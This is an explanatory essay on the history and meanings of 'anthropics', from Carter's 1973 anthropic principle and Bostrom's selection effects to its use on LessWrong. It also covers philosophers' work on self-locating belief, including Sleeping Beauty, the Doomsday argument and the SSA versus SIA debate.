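# The term "anthropics": its history, its use on LessWrong and in philosophy, and what it is confused with

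## From Carter's anthropic principle to Bostrom's selection effects, 1973 to 2002

Anthropics is the study of what follows from existing as an observer at a particular place and time. People use this informal name mostly on the web forum LessWrong and related sites. It comes from "anthropic principle", a term the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1973 for a rule about interpreting evidence in cosmology.

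The rule deals with a kind of bias that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an observation selection effect. He opens *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the first chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, with an example that goes back to the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Suppose someone nets a hundred fish from a pond and every one is longer than six inches. The catch is not good evidence that the pond holds no small fish if small fish can slip through the mesh. A finer net would remove that bias, but no better instrument can remove an observation selection effect, which arises because somebody has to be there to have the evidence at all. For instance, humans would have found life on their own planet however rare life is, since nobody lives on the planets where it never began.

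### Dirac, Dicke and the origin of the name

The anthropic principle came out of a dispute about a numerical coincidence. In 1937 the physicist Paul Dirac pointed out that the electric force between a proton and an electron is about 10³⁹ times as strong as the gravitational force between them. The age of the universe, measured in units of the time light takes to cross an electron, is also about 10³⁹. Dirac did not think this was an accident. The second number grows as the universe ages, so the first must grow too if they are to stay equal. He therefore proposed that gravity weakens over time.

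Robert Dicke, a physicist at Princeton, replied in *Nature* in 1961 that the coincidence needs no new law. Dirac had treated the present as a random moment. But physicists need carbon, which forms inside stars and reaches planets only after some of those stars have burned out. So nobody can measure the age of the universe much before the first stars have died, or long after most of them have gone dark. Any measured age will therefore be close to the lifetime of a star, which ordinary physics already ties to Dirac's large number. In a 1958 lecture, quoted at length in Bettini's *Anthropic Reasoning in Cosmology*, Dicke put the limits at roughly a billion years and 10¹⁴ years. That range is wide, but the coincidence only concerned orders of magnitude. Dirac answered that there was no decisive argument and, according to Kragh's *The Road to the Anthropic Principle* (2010), preferred the assumption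 under which life need never end.

Carter had read about Dirac's coincidence in a textbook as a student at Cambridge and wanted a conventional explanation for it. Carter's 1970 talk at Princeton contained most of the later principle in different terms. It described a "cognizable subset" of possible universes, meaning those in which anyone could exist to know about them. In 1972 the physicist Freeman Dyson reported the idea in print as Carter's "principle of cognizability", a label that did not last. John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist, asked Carter to put something on record. Carter did so in September 1973 at an astronomical symposium for the five-hundredth anniversary of Copernicus's birth, apparently in place of a speaker who had failed to turn up. Kragh's introduction places the talk in Warsaw, but Kragh's later text and Bettini both place it in Kraków. The printed version followed in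 1974.

By then the principle was called "anthropic", from the Greek for human being. Bettini traces the word to the theologian Frederick Tennant, who coined it in the late 1920s. Tennant was arguing for purpose in nature, which is close to the opposite of what Carter had in mind.

### The weak and the strong principle

In *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, Carter presented the anthropic principle as a protest against taking Copernicus too far. Copernicus gave astronomers good reason not to assume that we are at the centre of the universe, but Carter thought that many cosmologists had wrongly inferred from this that our situation is typical in every respect. The anthropic principle corrects this inference by stating that "the conditions necessary for our presence as observers" limit what we should expect to see.

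The weak version says that theorists must allow for our location in space and time being "necessarily privileged to the extent of being compatible with our existence as observers". Dicke's argument is the model case, and Carter recast it as a prediction. In units that set the speed of light, the gravitational constant and Planck's constant to one, the theory of stars puts a typical star's lifetime at about 1/m³, where m is the mass of the proton, or about 10⁶⁰ units of time. Observers should therefore find themselves in a universe about 10⁶⁰ units old, which matches its observed age.

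Under the strong version, the universe as a whole, including its fundamental parameters, "must be such as to admit the creation of observers" at some point. Carter applied this to another coincidence, that in the same units the density of the universe roughly equals the square of its expansion rate. The match holds only if the curvature of space is small. With a large positive curvature, the universe would have collapsed before stars could complete their evolution, and with a large negative one, matter would have dispersed before it could form galaxies. Neither universe would contain observers. Later in the paper, Carter suggested more tentatively that similar reasoning might explain why gravity is weak. If gravity were rather stronger, all ordinary stars would be blue giants, which carry heat outwards by radiation, and none would be red dwarfs, which carry it by convection. Carter speculated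 that planets may form only around stars that have gone through a convective phase. If so, a universe with stronger gravity would have no planets and presumably no observers.

Carter held that a prediction from the weak principle can be a complete physical explanation, but that one from the strong principle leaves a physicist unsatisfied, because a deeper theory might still derive the value in question. A prediction from the strong principle becomes an explanation only if one supposes a "world ensemble", a collection of universes with every combination of constants, of which observers can see only the habitable ones. Carter called the ensemble a last resort. Kragh attaches this condition to the weak principle, but the 1974 text attaches it to the strong one.

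Much of the later trouble came from the word "must" in the strong principle. Lewis and Barnes (2021), in *The Trouble with "Puddle Thinking"*, read it as the "must" of inference, as when we see frost on the ground and conclude that it must be cold outside. On that reading, the principle doesn't claim that observers cause the universe or that anyone intended them. But it risks looking empty, as critics had long said of the weak version. The philosopher John Leslie replied that a tautology can help explain something, and Bostrom repeats his example in *Anthropic Principles*, the third chapter of *Anthropic Bias*. It is a tautology that three fours make twelve, yet it helps explain why a wood is dangerous if three groups of four lions went in and eleven lions came out. The explanation also needs the facts about the lions, and an anthropic explanation likewise depends on facts about the world,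 such as whether other universes exist.

### Carter's version in terms of probability

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, gave the idea a more exact form. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, tells an investigator to compare how probable the evidence is on each hypothesis. Carter's point was that the investigator must first put the right probabilities into the rule. Write p₀ for the raw probability that a theory assigns to a result X, and S for all the conditions that had to hold for anyone to make the observation. The probability to use is then

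p_S(X) = p₀(X given S)

Scientists routinely make this correction for their instruments. Carter imagines a farmer who is losing wheat and suspects either mice or rats. The farmer sets a trap and catches a mouse. If the trap is too small for rats, it would almost certainly have caught a mouse first on either theory, so the farmer has learned nothing about which animal is to blame. The anthropic principle adds that S must also include the investigators' own limits as living things.

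Carter's main example is life on other planets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that observers evolve on one habitable planet in two on hypothesis A, and on one in a million on hypothesis B. The evidence is that the first habitable planet anyone examined has observers on it. That planet was the examiners' own. Once S includes this fact, the probability of finding observers there is 1 on both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1 to 1 and an undecided person should stay undecided. Without this fact, the probabilities would be 1/2 and 1/1,000,000, a ratio of 500,000 to 1 in favour of A, enough to make that person nearly certain that life is abundant. Finding observers on a planet chosen at random around some other star would count for A at the full 500,000 to 1.

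*A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* states that the result requires observers to exist somewhere under both hypotheses. If the universe has ten million habitable planets, B predicts that about ten have observers, and the chance that none do is below 1 in 20,000, so the condition is met for practical purposes. If there are only a thousand habitable planets, the odds under B are roughly a thousand to one against observers existing anywhere, so the fact that any exist is strong evidence against B.

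More evidence of the same kind would not help. Bostrom imagines a telepath who asks every intelligent species in the cosmos whether life evolved on its planet. All of them answer yes, but the telepath learns nothing about how easily life begins without knowing how many species replied or how many planets there are. Ian Hacking and some other philosophers object that the fact to explain is that life arose on *this* planet, Earth in particular, and that fact is more probable if life is common. Bostrom rejects this framing.

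Dirac's argument fails in the same way as the farmer's. On Dirac's theory the two large numbers agree at all times, while on the standard theory they agree only during one epoch, so the raw probabilities favour Dirac. But observers who depend on a star can live only in that epoch, and once S includes this fact, the advantage disappears. Carter answers the objection that creatures with no need of stars could live at other times by saying that we are not such creatures, and that our dependence on a star is a known fact which belongs in S. An opponent could instead treat that dependence as evidence and suppose that most observers live without stars. Our own case would then be improbable on both theories, and again neither would have an advantage.

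Carter used the principle to support a conclusion as well as to undermine others. Human evolution took a large part of the time available before the Sun burns out. If evolution usually ran much faster than that, observers would expect to find themselves early in their star's life. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, the few observers that evolve in time will tend to appear late, as humans did. Carter concluded that life like ours is rare even on favourable planets, and that our evolution probably included one or two highly improbable steps. These are substantive claims, so the principle that led to them cannot be a mere tautology.

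### A name with too many meanings

In the 1983 paper, Carter also apologised for the term "anthropic". Carter had not guessed how widely it would spread, and wrote that otherwise "I would have been more careful in my original choice of words." The word suggests a principle about mankind, but any extraterrestrial civilisation would also have to allow for its own position. Carter suggested that "self-selection principle" might be a better name, and wished the strong version were called something like "the cognition principle". In a talk two decades later, *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, Carter (2004) again doubted the choice but thought it was too late to change. Carter also complained that people had borrowed the term for the idea that someone designed the universe for our kind of life. That idea contradicted the original meaning, and Carter would have called it a "finality principle".

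Much of that borrowing goes back to *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), a book of some 700 pages by the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler that brought the subject to a wide public. They kept Carter's labels but changed their meanings. Their weak principle covers the observed values of all physical quantities, so it includes much of what Carter had called strong. It also refers to sites for "carbon-based life", where Carter had written of observers. Bostrom objects that the restriction to carbon undermines their claim that the weak principle is a tautology, since an observer could logically be made of something else.

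Barrow and Tipler's strong principle is worded much like Carter's, but they offered three interpretations that Carter had not proposed: that the universe was designed to produce observers, that observers are necessary to bring the universe into being, or that other universes are necessary for ours to exist. They also added a Final Anthropic Principle, according to which intelligent information-processing must arise and will then never die out. The science writer Martin Gardner suggested renaming it the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle, or CRAP.

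Bettini argues that anthropic reasoning became commonly associated with cosmic purpose only after this book, although a few authors, including Wheeler, had tended to connect the two earlier. The association is misleading because selection among many universes competes with design as an explanation, so anyone who accepts selection has less need of design.

### Bostrom's reconstruction

Bostrom found more than thirty "anthropic principles" when he surveyed the literature for *Anthropic Bias*. Some described selection effects, others were speculative hypotheses about the universe, and a number made no clear sense. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* calls the word "anthropic" a misnomer because the reasoning has nothing in particular to do with *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom kept the term "anthropic reasoning", but *Anthropic Bias* set out to build a theory of observation selection effects and kept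 only the principles that bear on them.

Even Carter's versions turned out to be too weak for that purpose, as *Anthropic Principles* shows with a problem about very large universes. If space is infinite, random processes will eventually produce any arrangement of matter, including a brain in the state of reading any given number off a dial. Suppose one theory of such a universe puts the temperature of the background radiation left over from the big bang at 2.7 kelvin, which is what astronomers measure, and another puts it at 3.1. Somebody somewhere will almost certainly record 2.7 under either theory. If the evidence is only that someone has recorded 2.7, it favors neither theory, and no telescope could ever decide between them. Carter's principles don't help, since they rule out only the places that have no observers.

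Bostrom's solution is to ask what an observer should expect to see, given that nearly all observers record 2.7 if the first theory is true and 3.1 if the second is. He relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers in your reference class who actually exist. The reference class is the set of observers from which you imagine yourself drawn. Under a rival rule, the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist who could be you. The two rules give different results in the planets example, where SIA would not leave the odds at 1 to 1, and for the Doomsday argument, the argument that humanity may not last long, based on one's place in the sequence of human births.

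In 2004 Carter restated the principle in a form close to SSA, citing Bostrom's book. The restatement gives equal prior probability to being any of the observers "sufficiently comparable with ourselves". Carter saw that this leaves open who is comparable, and asked whether a physicist such as Dirac or Dicke should carry more weight than a child who dies before learning to count. He thought the answer made no practical difference for the rough applications then in the literature.

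Azhar and Linnemann (2025), in *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, think the problem starts earlier, with Carter's phrase "our presence as observers". Physicists apply the principle using effective theories, which hold only over a limited range of energies or distances and have no term for an observer. The phrase therefore has no unique reading within them. If it meant the presence of Joe, a 24-year-old from Cambridge, the necessary conditions would include the meeting of Joe's parents, which has no bearing on cosmology. Azhar and Linnemann propose replacing the observer with a physical condition that the theory can express, which they call δ. They point out that Carter's argument about the age of the universe depends only on heavy elements and sufficiently energetic stars, so the estimate would be the same if no one had ever evolved. They raise a related doubt about Bayesian versions of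 the argument, which need the probability of life given a cosmological theory. If the theory cannot express "life", it is unclear what would determine that probability.

This is a fair account of what Carter calculated, but the observer still has a role. Azhar and Linnemann doubt that any algorithm could pick out δ. A condition as broad as slight unevenness in the early universe would suit almost any conceivable creature and so would predict very little. They accept that a physicist has to think about what observers at least somewhat like humans require to find a narrower condition.

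## How LessWrong came to say "anthropics", and how philosophers say it differently

Bostrom argued about these problems on internet mailing lists for several years before *Anthropic Bias* came out, and some of the people on those lists later wrote for LessWrong. One of them was Wei Dai, a computer engineer, who in January 1998 started a list about the idea that all possible universes exist. In *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list* (1998), Dai proposed topics such as what probability to assign to being in a given universe, and whether to expect, before looking, that one's universe has many observers. The first paper Dai recommended was Bostrom's "Investigations into the Doomsday Argument".

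### From the mailing lists to LessWrong

In March 1999 Bostrom discussed the Doomsday argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who later founded LessWrong. Both were on the Extropians list, whose members hoped that technology would overcome ageing and other human limits. The discussion started from a puzzle in which eleven people have the correct digit and nine have nine different wrong ones. Yudkowsky reasoned that anyone in the group probably has the right digit. Bostrom pointed out that the same reasoning leads to the Doomsday argument, and asked if Yudkowsky accepted that too.

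Yudkowsky doubted the reasoning because it seemed to favour the view that everyone has the same digit, whichever digit one happened to get. Bostrom replied in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations* (1999) that this depends on the hypotheses. One hypothesis might be that everybody has the same digit, which could be any of the ten, and the other that each digit belongs to a tenth of the people. Finding that you have a 7 would then favour neither, because the chance of that was one in ten on both. If the first hypothesis were instead that everybody has a 7, your 7 would favour it by ten to one. The Doomsday argument is like this second case, because an early place in the sequence of births is more probable if the sequence is short.

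Yudkowsky also objected that every earlier generation would have been wrong to use the argument. Bostrom replied that the argument implies only that people have underestimated the risk that few more generations will follow, not that ours is the last. He granted that it would have misled the first humans, but said their position was atypical. He thought the right test is whether more people would be right if everyone who ever lives used the argument than if nobody did. In this exchange Yudkowsky wrote of "the Anthropic principle", and neither used the noun "anthropics".

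Two years later Dai proposed to do without such reasoning, because nobody knew how to choose the reference class. Dai's *no need for anthropic reasoning* (2001) describes an oracle, a machine without consciousness that answers questions to achieve some goal, such as social welfare. Most proposed reference classes would exclude it. The oracle simulates all possible worlds and finds every copy of itself that is about to answer the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would happen if all the copies gave it, and it gives the answer with the best result. Dai argued that people can do the same when they bet on a coin. They have copies in worlds where the coin landed heads and in worlds where it landed tails, so they can compare the results of all the copies betting one way or the other, without asking how probable heads is.

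Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the list, answered that decision theory is for getting what one wants, while anthropic reasoning is for finding something out. He also thought the oracle would still need to know how much weight the heads worlds have relative to the tails worlds, which reintroduces something like a probability. Dai replied that anthropic reasoning "can't exist apart from a decision theory", because nothing constrains a belief that has no effect on what anyone does. Both positions still have supporters on LessWrong.

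Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* reached the Extropians list in April 2003, during another argument about doomsday. Mitchell Porter had expressed a cosmic version of the Doomsday Argument as an inequality. Suppose civilisations that spread across their galaxy have N times the population of those that die young. If we should expect to be typical observers, and we seem to be in a small civilisation, then the ones that die young must be at least N times as common, since otherwise most observers would live in the large ones. The programmer Hal Finney, in *Re: Doomsday vs Diaspora* (2003), found this clearer than a paper the list had discussed some months earlier, and added that "fans of the Doomsday Argument" might like to know about Bostrom's book.

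LessWrong opened in 2009, and much of this discussion moved there. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai had posted to the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003 and to the everything list from 1998, and began posting on LessWrong in its first year. In September 2009 alone, Dai, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong wrote at least five LessWrong posts with "anthropic" or "anthropics" in their titles. Armstrong, a researcher, went on to write a good deal about the subject.

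The noun is in two of those titles, both by Yudkowsky. "Forcing Anthropics: Boltzmann Brains" was posted on 7 September and is about brains that form by chance out of random matter. "Outlawing Anthropics: An Updateless Dilemma" followed a day later and drew 210 comments. It presents a problem for updateless decision theory (UDT), the proposal to choose the policy that looks best before any evidence arrives. These are the earliest uses found so far, but the noun is probably older. Yudkowsky put it in a title without explanation, so he must have expected readers to understand it, and physicists or members of the older lists could easily have shortened "anthropic reasoning" to "anthropics" before he did.

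### What the forums mean by it

LessWrong now has two pages on the subject, and they define it differently. The page "Anthropics" defines it as the study of what we can learn about the world from the fact that we make observations of a given kind at all, regardless of their content. Its example, like Carter's, is a universe whose physical laws support life.

The other page, *Observation Selection Effect*, by LessWrong users steven0461 and Kaj_Sotala, starts from bias. Their example is a telephone poll that reaches only the wealthy, where Bostrom used Eddington's net. They define an observation selection effect as a correlation between the observer's existence and some property of the thing observed, and say that people sometimes call the study of such effects "anthropic reasoning" or "anthropics". They also list rival rules, including SSA, SIA and full non-indexical conditioning, under which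 you update on the fact that somebody exists with exactly your experiences. They note that some people write "SIA" when they mean SIA and SSA together.

The EA Forum is where members of the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good. Its page *Anthropics*, last edited in January 2022, defines the term in one line as "the study of observation selection effects". The posts filed there are more informative. Several concern the "anthropic shadow", the idea that we may underestimate how likely some catastrophes are because nobody would be here to look back on them if they had happened recently. Others apply anthropics to nuclear war, global warming, the search for aliens, and average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare.

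None of these definitions quite fits what people discuss under the word. The Doomsday argument depends on what an observer finds, a birth rank of around a hundred billion, but LessWrong's first definition sets aside the content of observations. The same page lists Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about someone who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss, as a related topic. But Beauty is certain to wake at least once however the coin lands, so she can't infer the result from the bare fact that she observes something. Her difficulty is that she doesn't know which day it is. In practice, people on the forums use "anthropics" for almost any problem in which one's own position might count as evidence. Wiktionary's looser definition, labeled "philosophy", comes closer to this use because it covers reasoning with the anthropic principle "or related considerations".

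### An argument about charity

People have stretched the word further than that, to cover writing that has nothing to do with observers. One example is Jonah Sinick's LessWrong post "Earning to Give vs. Altruistic Career Choice Revisited", from 2 June 2013, which argues that most people who want to do good would do more through their work itself than by taking a well-paid job and donating the money.

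The comments moved on to whether donors should try to prevent human extinction, and Yudkowsky argued that the stakes were enormous. About 10¹¹ people have been born on Earth so far, and if humanity survives and spreads, the future might hold about 10⁸⁰ people. Another commenter replied that anyone who thinks they are special to the order of one in 10⁷⁰ is almost certainly wrong about something. Yudkowsky answered that this doubt must lead to the conclusion either that the huge future will never happen, which is the Doomsday argument, or that we are not really at the start of it because we live in a simulation.

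A third commenter then suggested that humans might never leave the solar system. Yudkowsky replied that whether this was anthropics depended on the reasoning behind it. An estimate based only on the cost of interstellar travel was not anthropics, but one that also considered how unusual our position would be was. He also counted rejecting "all this anthropic stuff" as anthropics, since that was an implicit theory of anthropics, and treating our influence as more uncertain than other things. In his view, only someone who took the known laws of physics and our apparent situation at face value was not doing anthropics. The third commenter had used the word much more narrowly, for a rule that an observer should reason as if drawn at random from some set, and at first could not see how declining to use such a rule was itself anthropics.

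Yudkowsky's view has some merit, because anyone who forecasts the far future has to decide how much weight to give our early position as evidence, and ignoring it means giving it none. But the exemption for taking our position at face value is hard to defend on the same grounds. Suppose one possible future has 10⁶⁹ times as many people as another. Under SSA, our early place is 10⁶⁹ times less probable in the larger one. SIA makes the larger one 10⁶⁹ times more probable to begin with, so the two factors cancel. Bostrom, who rejects SIA, mentions in the notes to the *Preprint archive* on his website that the cancellation is exact. Someone who takes our position at face value therefore ends up with the same odds as a supporter of SIA, and by Yudkowsky's own test that should also count as an implicit theory.

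### Self-locating belief

Philosophers came to the subject by studying the word "I". In "The Problem of the Essential Indexical" (1979), John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell them they were making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each trip around the aisle. Eventually Perry realised that the torn sack was in his own trolley, and he stopped to fix it.

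Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped because he came to believe "I am making a mess". No description of the shopper can replace the "I" in this explanation. Even the belief that John Perry was making a mess would not explain why he stopped, unless he also believed that he was John Perry.

David Lewis went further the same year, in "Attitudes *De Dicto* and *De Se*". He imagines two gods who each know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. But neither knows which of the two he is. If that is possible, someone can know everything about what the world is like and still have something to learn.

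Lewis used centred worlds, an idea he took from W. V. Quine, to describe what the gods lack. Philosophers often treat a belief as dividing the possible worlds into those where it is true and those where it is false. A centred world, written ⟨w, i, t⟩, is a possible world w with a marked centre, which consists of an individual i and usually a time t. An ordinary belief, such as that it rained in Paris on a certain date, has the same truth value at every centre within a world, but a self-locating belief, such as "I throw thunderbolts", can be true at one centre and false at another. Each god has narrowed the possible worlds to one but can't tell which of two centres in that world is their own.

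Philosophers disagree about whether this apparatus is needed. Perry preferred to say that people believe ordinary propositions, and that the difference lies in the state of mind in which they believe them. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that "I" isn't special. On their view, Perry's shopper is an example of a familiar problem, that people can believe something about a thing under one description but not another. For example, someone may know that Clark Kent is in the room without knowing that Superman is.

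None of this involved probability at first. Adam Elga's short paper "Self-Locating Belief and the Sleeping Beauty Problem" (2000), published in *Analysis*, did much to change that. Elga asked what credence, or degree of belief, Beauty should have that the coin landed heads when she doesn't know what day it is. Answering this meant assigning credences to centred worlds as well as to worlds, and the usual rules for revising credences give little guidance on how to do that. For example, someone can rationally be certain at noon that it is noon and certain an hour later that it is not, without having found a mistake. Andy Egan and Michael Titelbaum's entry on self-locating beliefs in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers both the older question of what such beliefs are about and the newer question of how to update them.

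### Where the two meet

The forum and academic subjects overlap only partly. Perry's shopper has a problem of self-locating belief but no selection effect, because nothing about the sugar depended on whether anyone was there to see it. The hard cases arise when a fact about one's own place seems to be evidence about what the world is like. The Doomsday argument, for example, uses the self-locating belief "I am about the hundred-billionth human" as evidence about how many humans there will ever be.

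| | "Anthropics" on the forums | "Self-locating belief" in philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Selection effects, and almost any use of one's own position as evidence | Any belief about who, where or when one is |
| Main question | What to believe about the world, and often what to do | What such beliefs are, and how to revise them |
| Typical cases | Doomsday, alien life, extinction risk, simulations | The shopper, the two gods, Sleeping Beauty |
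| Vocabulary | SSA, SIA, reference class, UDT | Indexicals, centred worlds, credence |
| Where it appears | LessWrong, the EA Forum, personal blogs | Philosophy journals and encyclopedias |

The contrast between believing and doing is only a matter of emphasis, since Perry's example was about action from the start and much forum writing is about belief alone. Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory for Self-Locating Beliefs* (2017) uses both vocabularies in its title and looks for the correct decision in such problems rather than the correct probability. Armstrong describes the theory as a version of UDT for anthropic cases, which links it to what Dai suggested in 2001.

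Bostrom has used both "anthropic" and "self-locating" since the beginning. In 2002 he published *Anthropic Bias* and, in the *Journal of Philosophy*, "Self-locating belief in big worlds". In 2003 he used both terms in one title, "The Mysteries of Self-Locating Belief and Anthropic Reasoning". Joe Carlsmith, who has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, used the forum's word, "anthropics". In October 2021 he posted a four-part defence of SIA on the EA Forum, including "An aside on betting in anthropics", and he followed it in November with "Anthropics and the Universal Distribution".

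Physicists and philosophers also use the adjective, writing about "anthropic reasoning" in journals such as *Analysis* and *Physical Review D*. The noun "anthropics" is the main sign that a writer reads LessWrong, though not a reliable one. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropics*, a paper in an archive for philosophers of science, uses the noun in its title for a method it attacks. It argues that anthropic reasoning has no sound connection with the selection effects that statisticians study, and that such reasoning fails to address whether statements containing "I" and "now" reduce to ordinary ones, which is close to the question Perry and Lewis raised in 1979.

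## Why no theory of anthropics has won

Simple selection effects, such as the one in Eddington's net, cause little argument. Even Burock's *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (2025) accepts that we can observe only a universe compatible with our existence.

There is also little dispute when everyone knows how many observers there are. In an example from John Leslie, three people receive an emerald in one century, and five thousand others receive one several centuries later. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. SSA and SIA both give a probability of 5000/5003 that you are in the later century, and if everyone with an emerald bet that way, only three would lose. The two rules give different probabilities when the hypotheses imply different numbers of observers.

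### Sleeping Beauty

The simplest example of this is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell these wakings apart. What credence should she have in heads when she wakes?

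Either rule can be applied by treating each waking as a separate observer. Under SSA, Beauty gives each outcome its ordinary probability of 1/2 and divides that among the wakings the outcome produces. Heads produces one waking, which gets the full 1/2, while tails produces two, which get 1/4 each. Her credence in heads is therefore 1/2, and philosophers call people who give this answer halfers.

Under SIA, Beauty reasons as if her current waking were drawn at random from all the wakings that might occur. There are three, and each occurs with probability 1/2, so she gives each a credence of 1/3. Only one of them follows heads, so her credence in heads is 1/3. People who give this answer are called thirders.

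The halfer's best argument is that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking and has no reason to change her mind. A thirder has to explain why she should lower her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3 after an event she was certain would happen. That change conflicts with the Reflection Principle, which holds roughly that if you know what you will rationally believe tomorrow, you should believe it today. Elga, who defended 1/3, treated Sleeping Beauty as a counterexample to the principle.

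In the thirder's best argument, someone tells Beauty that it is Monday. Under SIA, heads and tails are then equally likely. Under SSA, her credence in heads rises to 2/3, because she had assigned 1/2 to Monday with heads and only 1/4 to Monday with tails. But the experimenters wake her on Monday either way, so they could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. The halfer would then be 2/3 confident that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads. Some halfers avoid this by rejecting the standard rule for updating.

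Repeating the experiment doesn't settle the matter. In a thousand runs there will be about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails. If Beauty always guesses tails, she will be right in two thirds of her wakings but in only half of the runs. Armstrong points out that the frequency supports either answer, depending on whether one counts wakings or runs.

### The Doomsday argument and the reference class

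The halfer's move from 1/2 to 2/3 is a small Doomsday argument, in which a Monday waking takes the place of an early birth.

Suppose that the total number of humans who will ever live is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that you are about the 100 billionth. Under SSA, the probability of having exactly your birth rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is smaller and 1 in 200 trillion if it is larger. That favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, so your credence in it should rise from 50% to 99.9%, without any evidence about wars or pandemics. Even if you had started at 10%, you would end above 99%.

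Under SIA the larger total starts with an advantage of 1,000 to 1, which cancels this shift and leaves you at 50%.

Another difficulty for SSA is that its results depend on the reference class. The calculation for Beauty counted only her wakings in the experiment. Suppose the class also includes 98 wakings on ordinary days, which she can easily tell from those in the laboratory. On heads, 1 waking in 99 is in the laboratory, and on tails, 2 in 100 are. Finding herself there now favours tails by nearly two to one, so her credence in heads falls to about 0.34. As the class grows, her credence approaches 1/3, so a halfer can almost become a thirder without any change to the experiment. Under SIA, the answer is 1/3 with either class.

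The choice of reference class matters just as much for the Doomsday argument. If your class contains only people with a birth rank close to yours, your rank is equally probable whether the total number of humans is small or large, and the argument fails. But a class can be too narrow to be useful in cosmology. In Bostrom's example of the two theories about background radiation, a class containing only observers who record 2.7 kelvin would make that reading certain on both theories, so the reading would be evidence for neither. Someone who wants to use SSA in cosmology without accepting the Doomsday argument needs a class narrow enough to block the argument but wide enough for such readings to count as evidence, and there is no agreed rule for choosing one. Bostrom considered borderline members such as people who have never heard of the problem, artificial intelligences and angels. According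 to Burock, he ended up counting moments of experience instead of whole observers.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the reference class problem is only apparent. In their method, Full Indexical Conditioning, a reasoner called Alice multiplies two probabilities: that someone with exactly her memories exists, and that a random draw from the reference class would pick her if she does. Suppose Alice was born in Wales and wants to compare its population with that of the United States. The product is proportional to

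N(Wales) / [N(Wales) + N(USA)]

which is the Welsh share of the two populations. If she widens the class to the United Kingdom and North America, the denominator changes. But the new fraction equals the British share of the total multiplied by the Welsh share of Britain, so she still learns about the Welsh share. They conclude that the class doesn't matter as long as it is at least as large as the group in question.

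The result in the Doomsday case depends on that condition. A question about all the humans who will ever live requires a class that includes future humans, and the method then multiplies the probability of each total N by 1/N. Brewer and colleagues call this a mild effect, but it favors a total of 200 billion over 200 trillion by the same 1,000 to 1. Their estimate of our birth rank, about 50 billion, doesn't change that ratio. Anyone who avoids the Doomsday argument by leaving future people out of the class will reject the condition.

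### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment in which physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. In one, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and in the other it contains a trillion times as many. The evidence so far favours neither, but a cheap experiment would decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely to be true. Suppose they run the experiment anyway and the result favours the smaller universe by a million to one. Under SIA, the philosopher should still favour the larger universe by a million to one.

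This is Sleeping Beauty with bigger numbers. If the experimenters woke Beauty a trillion times on tails, her credence in heads under SIA would be about one in a trillion. Many people who are comfortable with 1/3 reject that answer, even though the same reasoning leads to both.

Carlsmith, who defends SIA, agrees that this is a very bad result, but argues that SSA leads to results at least as bad. He imagines that God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates one person in a red jacket. If it lands tails, God creates one person in a red jacket and a million in blue. You wake in the dark. Under SIA, you should think tails is a million times as likely as heads, and under SSA you should think they are equally likely. Then the lights come on and you see that your jacket is red. Under SIA, you should now think heads and tails are equally likely, and under SSA you should think heads is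 a million times as likely as tails.

The same is true in cosmology. Suppose both theories put Earth at the centre of a finite sphere of space and differ only in the sphere's size, and all other observers can tell they are not at the centre. The larger universe then contains no additional people who could be you, so under SIA you should wait for the experiment. Under SSA you should be confident that the universe is the smaller one, provided your reference class includes the distant observers.

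Carlsmith thinks SSA is worse because it also implies strange powers over ordinary events. In one example, a boulder is rolling towards a puppy and you are the only person who exists. You resolve to press a button that creates a trillion more people unless the boulder swerves. If they were going to exist, you would probably have been one of them, so under SSA you should expect the boulder to swerve. Even if its normal chance of swerving was one in a million, you should now think it a million times more likely to swerve than not.

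SIA has a weaker version of this problem. Suppose you are about to enter a sealed white room, and a machine will make a trillion copies of you, each in a room like yours, if the boulder swerves. Under SIA, you should expect the boulder to hit the puppy before you enter, but once inside you should be almost certain that it swerved. You can therefore predict that you will probably come to believe something false. Carlsmith accepts this and compares it to Beauty's change from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday.

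One LessWrong commenter called this style of defence whataboutism, since the faults of SSA are no evidence that SIA is right, and both could be wrong. That is a fair reply to the comparison, but Carlsmith also argues for SIA directly, on the grounds that your existence was not guaranteed and so can count as evidence.

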